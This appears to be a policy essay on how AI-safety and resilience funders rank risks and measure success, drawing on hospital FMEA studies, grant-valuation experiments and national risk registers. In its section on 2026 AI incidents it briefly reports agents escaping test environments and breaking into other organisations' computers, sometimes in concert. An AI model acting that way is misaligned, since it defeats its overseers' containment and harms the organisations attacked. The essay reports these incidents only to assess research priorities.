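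Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity as the nonprofit intended is as important as the money, which people tend to focus on. This matters for setting priorities because the Foundation can reduce harm through its control of the company as well as through grants. If its directors delayed the release of one dangerous model, they might prevent more harm than the whole grant programme, without spending any of the programme's money.

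Money from AI companies may also disappear when people most need it. If OpenAI's models caused a disaster that halved the value of the Foundation's stake, the Foundation could still afford grants of $130 million, but it might find it much harder to keep its $25 billion promise. Other philanthropy has a similar weakness. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says that the next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. A government that relied on such donors to pay for recovery would be exposed to a common-cause failure.

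### The UK's Systemic Safety Grants

The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. They pay for research on the infrastructure and social systems in which people use AI. Topics include disinformation during security incidents, AI in courts and hospitals, the skills of workers who rely on automation, and the privacy risks of wearable devices. A project at the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

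More than 300 groups applied, and over 150 outside reviewers helped reduce the list to 82. An expert panel then assessed these proposals for merit and potential impact before AISI made the final choice. Fewer than 7% of applicants got a grant. Because AISI chose among submitted proposals, a serious failure mode would have received no funding if nobody had written a good application about it.

AISI also backs research on AI models themselves through its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund's total is almost seven times the maximum for the systemic grants. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence which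 projects AISI selects. It would be sensible for the OpenAI Foundation to pay for model evaluations in the same way, with someone else choosing the recipients.

Model-focused and system-focused research overlap. At least four of the 20 systemic grants fund projects that study the behaviour of AI systems directly. One project tests agents that operate a computer, two examine whether agents cooperate or compete, and another looks at how an AI system should make hard choices. A single failure can also involve both kinds of research, as when the trading agents of several banks all sell at once. The cause may lie partly in the agents and partly in the market's rules, so a funder that paid for only one kind of research could miss part of the problem.

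The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists three objectives for the programme: to understand systemic risks, develop ways of operating AI safely at scale, and encourage different disciplines to work together. AISI expected insights within 12 months but set no target for reducing harm. This is reasonable for small exploratory grants, since their value may lie in showing what to fund next. AISI could still have asked each team to name a decision that its findings might change.

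### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened a second scheme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for AI security research in general, and AISI also uses it to fund the priorities of its societal resilience team. There are four of these:

- *Critical overreliance* means depending on AI for decisions about energy, supply chains or telecommunications, so that an error could bring down a whole system.
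- *Emotional dependence* can make users of AI companions easier to manipulate.
- *Fraud and crime* includes more convincing scams.
- *Financial instability* could result from AI agents whose decisions affect one another.

The team asked whether it could track and mitigate each risk, and required that the harm could be serious and that current or near-term AI could cause it. These criteria are close to tractability and severity, and the focus on current or near-term AI probably favours likely failures over remote ones. But the team published no scores, so another institute couldn't check whether the same criteria would give the same four risks.

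The Fund also applies a version of neglectedness by requiring applicants to propose research that wouldn't happen without its money. This tests neglectedness more directly than counting how much others spend, although applicants have an obvious reason to say that nobody else will pay.

AISI normally pays these grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and sets financial and other performance measures in the grant agreement. This protects public money but favours universities over small nonprofits that can't pay salaries while they wait for the money.

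### Credits, software and cash

Some recent commitments consist largely of access to AI. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UK government is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash.

A credit is worth less than cash if the laboratory would rather buy something else. Suppose that with £200 million in cash, it would spend £30 million on AI models and the rest on scientists and equipment. The first £30 million of credits is as good as cash. If each further pound of credit is worth only 10p to the laboratory, the remaining £170 million is worth £17 million, so the whole contribution is worth £47 million. But access could be worth more than its price if it includes models that the laboratory couldn't otherwise buy.

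OpenAI has made an even larger commitment to cybersecurity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a package of AI tools, training and technical help for operators of essential US services, with plans to extend it to other countries. This commitment is separate from the Foundation's grants, but both aim to protect organisations that society depends on, so the Foundation should check which organisations the company already helps before it pays for similar work.

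OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a smaller programme that provides only access to a biology model. The model is available to approved developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Defenders may benefit from having such a model before attackers do. The programme's value depends on how well OpenAI screens users, since the same knowledge could help someone make a pathogen.

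### Grants for secure AI systems

The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, funds technical robustness at a scale between AISI's small grants and the OpenAI Foundation's programme. Its *Request for Proposals* offers $4.5–5.5 million a year, usually in grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000. It covers tools that use AI to find security flaws, mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, cryptography, and decentralised computing. Earlier grants paid for a database of AI security incidents and realistic tests of language models' hacking ability.

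The institute argues that security work done mostly by hand and after the fact can't keep up with attacks that use AI. This argument largely determines what it will fund, because it holds proposals outside its listed interests to a much higher standard. It asks grantees to report on their spending and agreed milestones. It has said that it is shifting the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round, so the annual figure is a poor guide to what a new applicant can expect.

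Foresight wants to support computing centres owned by communities or individuals, so that people can run AI models outside central control. These centres would keep working if a large provider failed and would make it harder for a few companies to gain too much power, but they would also make it harder to stop someone from running a dangerous model. A funder who worries mainly about concentration of power would rate such a project much higher than a funder who worries mainly about misuse would.

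### The proposal for US federal research

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, an AI policy fellow asks the US government to coordinate research on how AI abilities emerge and how to test for them, the security of hardware and infrastructure, and preparation for a world with many AI agents. Most of this is robustness research, but the last area also includes failures that spread from one agent to a whole system.

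The Federation appeals to "substantial expert consensus" on research priorities, and its three areas closely match the results of O'Brien and colleagues' survey. But respondents were divided on hardware security, so the survey supports the claim of consensus less well there than for testing and work on agents.

The second argument is that companies will leave gaps. A company has a strong incentive to fix a chatbot that annoys customers, but less reason to pay for basic research with no immediate product. When several companies' agents cause a failure together, it may be unclear who is liable, so each company may leave the problem to the others. Government money might therefore have a high marginal value, though this argument doesn't establish how much should go to each of the three areas.

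The Federation proposes a consortium led by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research. The government would pay for staff, companies would contribute models and computing power, and universities would provide researchers. DARPA could, for example, look for ways to let AI agents interact safely. The NSF could make small, fast grants through its existing EAGER and RAPID schemes. The Federation says that more than 10% of projects in an earlier fast-grant scheme led to transformative results. That may be an excellent rate for speculative work, but confirming it would require a comparison with slower grants.

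A fellowship for young researchers and managers of fast grants would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants, and could start as a $5–10 million pilot. The Federation also thinks that agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research money into security and assurance without new powers. This would be quicker than waiting for Congress, but it would take money from other projects. If the displaced project would have prevented $3 million of harm and the new one prevents $5 million, the net benefit is $2 million.

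For hardware with a clear specification, the Federation suggests an *advance market commitment*, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone builds it. For example, the government could promise $100 million for a secure computing cluster that passes an agreed test, and pay nothing if every design fails. The supplier bears the research risk, which may deter small firms, and the test has to resemble a real attack closely enough that passing it is evidence of security.

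### What counts as success

The table compares the main programmes by money, purpose, reasons and measures of success. The US figure covers only the proposed fellowship.

| Programme | Money | What it pays for | How the funder or proposer sets priorities | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Resilience | Over $130 million being finalised in June 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Argument from history, near-term risks, immediate impact | None stated |
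| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £4 million | Research on AI in infrastructure and society | Reviewers' judgement of merit and potential impact | General objectives without targets |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000–200,000 per project | AI security, including four resilience priorities | Serious near-term harms that AISI thinks it can track and mitigate | Milestones and performance measures for each project |
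| Foresight's security grants | $4.5–5.5 million a year | Secure software, cryptography, decentralised computing | Argument that existing security methods are too slow | Milestones for each project |
| US federal proposal | About $40 million a year | Testing, hardware security, preparation for many agents | Expert consensus and gaps left by companies | Annual survey of research progress |

Milestones show whether researchers did what they promised, but not whether anyone is safer. The Federation's annual survey would go a little further by identifying the most important remaining problems and potentially redirecting money towards them, but it would still measure research progress rather than reductions in harm.

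The cybersecurity programmes could measure their effects more directly. Suppose 100 water companies qualify for help and a funder can afford to help 50, chosen by lot. If 4% of companies suffer a serious attack each year without help, the funder should expect two attacks in each group. Halving the risk would reduce one group's expected number from two to one, but a difference that small could easily happen by chance. The funder would learn more by measuring how long each company takes to repair a known software flaw. If the companies with help take 10 days on average and the others take 40, the funder has probably learned after one year that its help speeds up repairs. It still has to estimate how many attacks exploit flaws that a company repaired too late.

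## How well rankings hold up when tested

Choosing water companies at random would test whether one programme works, but a funder can also test the ranking that led to it. Another group can repeat the exercise to see whether it gets the same order, the original group can try a different method, or someone can compare the ranking with what later happens.

### Two hospital teams and one process

Hospitals have carried out some of the clearest tests of repeatability. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes a test in which two teams analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can harm patients if staff get the dose wrong. The 14 participants worked in the same NHS trust and included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Both teams followed the same ground rules and set their scores by consensus.

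The two teams each listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Shebl reports this as a 17% overlap because she divides by the 100 combined entries, though each team found about a third of the failures the other found. The teams did not give any of the shared failures the same risk priority number.

| Failure on both lists | First team's score | Second team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
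| Nurse not told about a new prescription | 14 | 210 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Drug given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Test results not checked | 168 | 280 |
| Total for all 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |

The two teams also ranked the failures differently, which matters more than the second team's higher total, because scoring everything higher would leave the order the same. The orders agreed to some extent, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones), calculated from the published scores of the 17 shared failures. But the teams' top fives had no failure in common.

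The level of the scores does matter to a hospital that acts on every failure that scores above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 168, the first team would have had three failures to fix and the second would have had 34.

Shebl concluded that the results depend on who is in the team. For example, the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews in its map of the process, while the team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step. This explanation is plausible, but two teams are too few to show how much teams usually differ. Shebl also wanted each team to score its failures again on another day to measure how consistent its scores were, but the participants couldn't attend another meeting.

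Studies of radiotherapy suggest that people agree more when they score the same list. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, only 5% of the risk priority numbers differed significantly between two groups of staff, although one group had much less training in the method. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when few people give scores.

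Some disagreement may also reflect real differences between hospitals. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* compared two hospitals that used the same radiotherapy technique on the same equipment. Only six failure modes appeared in both hospitals' top 20, and the study attributes the differences mainly to how each hospital runs the procedure. Hospitals with different routines should have different rankings, but this can't explain why two funders disagree when both are ranking AI risks for the whole world.

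An agreed score can hide a lot of disagreement within a team. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes individually before agreeing on final scores at a meeting. For half of the failure modes, the individual scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than 5 points on a 10-point scale.

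### What nine AI safety grants were worth

Sempere (2022) ran a similar test on research funding in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. He asked six researchers how valuable nine grants had turned out to be, relative to one another. The grants totaled about $4 million and included support for Oxford research on the global politics of AI, a student fellowship and a series of policy seminars.

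Five of the researchers made their estimates in two ways. In the first, an app showed them pairs of grants, and they estimated how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's AI safety work. They gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer.

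The researchers often contradicted themselves. In 19 of the 45 cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. One researcher did this for six of the nine grants, and another for only one. Sempere thinks the ranges were generally too narrow. He adds that he may not have made clear whether he wanted the grants' actual or expected value, which could explain some of the narrowness.

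The researchers then discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates by dividing about 100 units of value among the grants. Sempere describes the new estimates as fairly concordant because the ranges mostly overlapped. For the Oxford grant, one researcher gave a range of 48 to 90, another −16 to 54 and a third 0.1 to 1,000. These ranges do overlap, but the third is so wide that it would overlap with almost any estimate, and the second includes negative values, which would mean the grant did harm. A funder deciding whether to renew the grant would still face a serious disagreement.

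Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since the six researchers may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. He suggests asking a separate group to make its own estimates. This would be a useful check, because all six were friends or colleagues whose judgement he trusted. It would also take little time, as the whole experiment required 20 to 40 hours of work.

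### One panel, two orders

A panel's ranking can also change with the question it is asked. In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only 20th of 24 by severity.

Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but everyone chose their top three concerns from the full list, so many of the votes for overreliance could have come from people who never rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed especially salient, or that experts were worried about something the severity rubric didn't capture. A funder should trust the severity ranking more if the first explanation is right, but the second would mean that this ranking leaves out something that matters.

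The study's data are public, so another researcher could help separate these explanations. If the experts who rated overreliance for severity chose it as a top concern less often than the others did, the difference in who answered would explain at least part of the gap. If they chose it just as often, the gap would more likely come from the questions.

Asking each expert to choose three risks also affects the ranking. A risk that every expert considers the fourth worst gets no votes, so it ranks below one that a fifth of them put first and the rest put last. Severity ratings would put the risk that everyone considers fourth worst well ahead.

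The two rankings agree better at the top. Three risks are in both top fives: weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and dangerous capabilities. Two top fives drawn at random from 24 risks would share about one on average, so three is reasonable agreement, though the same experts contributed to both rankings.

In a radiotherapy study, changing only the ranking method reversed the order of two failures, though the same people had scored them and the scores stayed the same. The British centre gave unnecessary coaching of a patient's breathing a severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 400. Staff overriding a failed check of the radiation dose had a severity of 9 but a risk priority number of only 360. The study also ranked failures by severity first, which put the overridden check above the unnecessary coaching.

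Separate AI surveys are harder to compare because few of their items match. The Delphi panel rated harms, while O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated research areas. The panel's high rating for weapons therefore doesn't confirm the respondents' high rating for tests of whether AI could help someone build weapons. Confidential computing is one of the few close matches. O'Brien's respondents considered it important but hard, and *AI Security Priorities* describes it the same way.

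Saeri and colleagues also report that their panel's probabilities were broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This gives some support to the overall level of concern but none to the ranking, because the probabilities of catastrophe for the 24 risks all lie between about 5% and 21.5%. They differ by little more than a factor of four, so errors of up to a factor of ten could put them in any order.

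### Checking a ranking against records

A hospital that has a record of past failures can check a ranking against it. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two teams' lists with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of.

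The teams' scores didn't match the reports either. Staff had recorded minor or no harm in the incidents, while the teams gave most of the corresponding failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10. The teams also expected most of these failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported them expected them about once a year.

The missing doses are the more convincing result, because even incomplete records can prove that a failure happens. Hospital staff don't report every mistake, so 22 reports in three years are a poor measure of how often failures happen, and the teams may have been right that they were common. The staff also knew how each incident had ended, whereas the teams had to imagine the consequences and may have assumed the worst. An AI funder could similarly use incident databases to find failures missing from a list.

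### The UK ranked pandemics first

National risk registers have existed long enough for a major event to test them. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010), which covers the emergencies the government considers most important, ranked pandemic disease as the highest risk on its matrix. A pandemic began ten years later, so the ranking looks like a success.

The details were much less accurate. In 2015, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* listed pandemic influenza separately from new infectious diseases. It estimated 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from influenza and about 100 from a new disease. An internal assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), put the maximum at 200 deaths for an outbreak like SARS. It based this on SARS itself, which had spread far less than influenza. Covid-19, caused by a related coronavirus, killed vastly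 more people.

The government therefore put the right risk first if pandemics count as a single risk, but if influenza and new diseases count separately, it put the wrong one first and greatly underestimated the other.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* concludes that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". According to NHS Providers (2024), the Inquiry found five major flaws in risk assessment, the first of which was relying too much on the single scenario of pandemic influenza. The Inquiry accepts that giving influenza priority was understandable, since it was and still is the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen, but objects that other diseases were effectively excluded.

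The scenario also determined what the government prepared for. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* explains that planners assumed half the population would fall ill with influenza and 2.5% of those people, about 840,000, would die. They didn't expect to contain the disease, so they planned to deal with its effects and didn't consider suppressing it. A funder could make the same mistake by identifying the right failure mode and then paying only for defences against one version of it.

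Hindsight can make the government's ranking look worse than it was. If an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance each year and a coronavirus pandemic 1%, the coronavirus would still come first about a quarter of the time. Its arrival therefore doesn't prove that the order of the probabilities was wrong. But the estimate of 200 deaths was a maximum, so a single event could refute it. The Inquiry also had a reason for its criticism that didn't depend on hindsight. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, and called the omission a "fundamental error".

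The UK government says it has since strengthened its national risk assessment and brought in more outside challenge. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) includes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen among the most significant risks. This entry covers many more possibilities, though planners still need several specific scenarios to decide what to buy.

### Did the AI incidents of 2026 confirm the survey?

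In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, sometimes by working together. O'Brien and colleagues had finished their survey more than a year earlier, so the incidents might seem to test its results.

Respondents rated several areas relevant to the break-ins highly. Better oversight of agents, which ranked fourth for promise, might have stopped the break-ins sooner. Tests of hacking ability, which ranked fifth, could have shown what the agents could do. Research on safety when several agents interact was also on the published list of the 15 most promising areas.

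But the incidents are just as relevant to access control and to isolating AI systems from other computers. Respondents considered both important but gave them low scores for tractability, so neither made the list. Someone who thought the survey's ranking was wrong could cite the same incidents.

With so many research areas, an incident is likely to match a highly ranked one by chance. O'Brien and colleagues had enough ratings to score 76 areas. If an incident were relevant to four of these, picked at random, there would be a 59% chance that at least one was in the top 15.

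The incidents also can't test most of what the respondents said. Importance concerned harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $10 billion. An agent that breaks out of a test shows that one step towards such harm is possible, but not how probable the harm is. Tractability concerned how much progress $10 million would bring, which the incidents don't show. The incidents don't count against low-ranked areas either, because failures there may be rarer or harder to notice. Developers found these cases partly because they were testing agents, and nobody runs a comparable test for the slow concentration of power.

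A fairer test would have researchers publish a ranked list of areas before any of the incidents happen, along with rules for deciding which areas an incident is relevant to. People who haven't seen the ranking would then apply these rules to every incident reported over two years. If highly ranked areas came up no more often than the others, that would count against the importance ratings, at least for the kinds of failure that people report.

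### Has a ranking moved any money?

There seems to be no published case of an AI funder changing its allocation because of the Delphi study or O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The funders described earlier give other reasons for their priorities, though some may have used the surveys privately. A grant to a highly ranked area wouldn't show that the ranking caused it, since the funder might have chosen the area anyway.

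Without such cases, nobody can check whether following a ranking leads to better grants. Hospitals have a related problem. Shebl's two teams made 65 recommendations, only nine of which both teams proposed, and the study didn't test any of the 65. In other hospitals, she notes, the same team scored the failures again after making changes, to see whether the scores had fallen. The new scores reflect the team's belief in its own improvements and don't measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

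A funder could run a better test by choosing some grants by lot. With 40 acceptable proposals and money for 20, it could choose ten using a ranking and ten by lot from the rest, then ask reviewers who don't know how each grant was chosen to judge the results after three years. With ten grants in each group, the funder could detect only a large difference, and the reviewers would be judging the research rather than the harm it prevented. Still, if the grants chosen by lot did just as well, the funder would have a reason to stop paying for the ranking.

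### Which errors repetition can reduce

Asking more people reduces random error. If their errors are independent, asking four times as many people halves the typical error in the average. This would help O'Brien and colleagues' survey, where one person's answer could change the order of the top areas.

Repeating a question can also expose an unclear definition, but someone then has to fix it. If Sempere had asked a hundred more researchers the same question, some would still have estimated actual value and others expected value. Delphi rounds help because experts see each other's reasons and can notice that they have understood a term differently.

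More answers don't remove a shared bias. Let b be the error that everyone shares, s the typical size of each person's own random error, and n the number of people. The average squared error of the group's mean is

b² + s²/n

If b is 10 percentage points and s is 20, a panel of 25 has a typical error of about 10.8 points and a panel of 100 about 10.2. The larger panel would report a much narrower margin of error but be almost as wrong. A second panel helps only if its members don't share the bias, for example because they come from other fields.

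Repeating the ratings doesn't settle differences in values. Saeri and colleagues find that disagreement about which groups are exposed to a risk is largely about facts, so better evidence could resolve it, while disagreement about who should be responsible is largely about values. Severity ratings mix the two. Two experts may agree on what an authoritarian takeover would involve, but one considers it as bad as a million deaths and the other as bad as 100 million. Their average is about 50 million, which neither of them believes. A panel of a thousand experts would show how common each view is, but the funder would still have to decide which one to act on.
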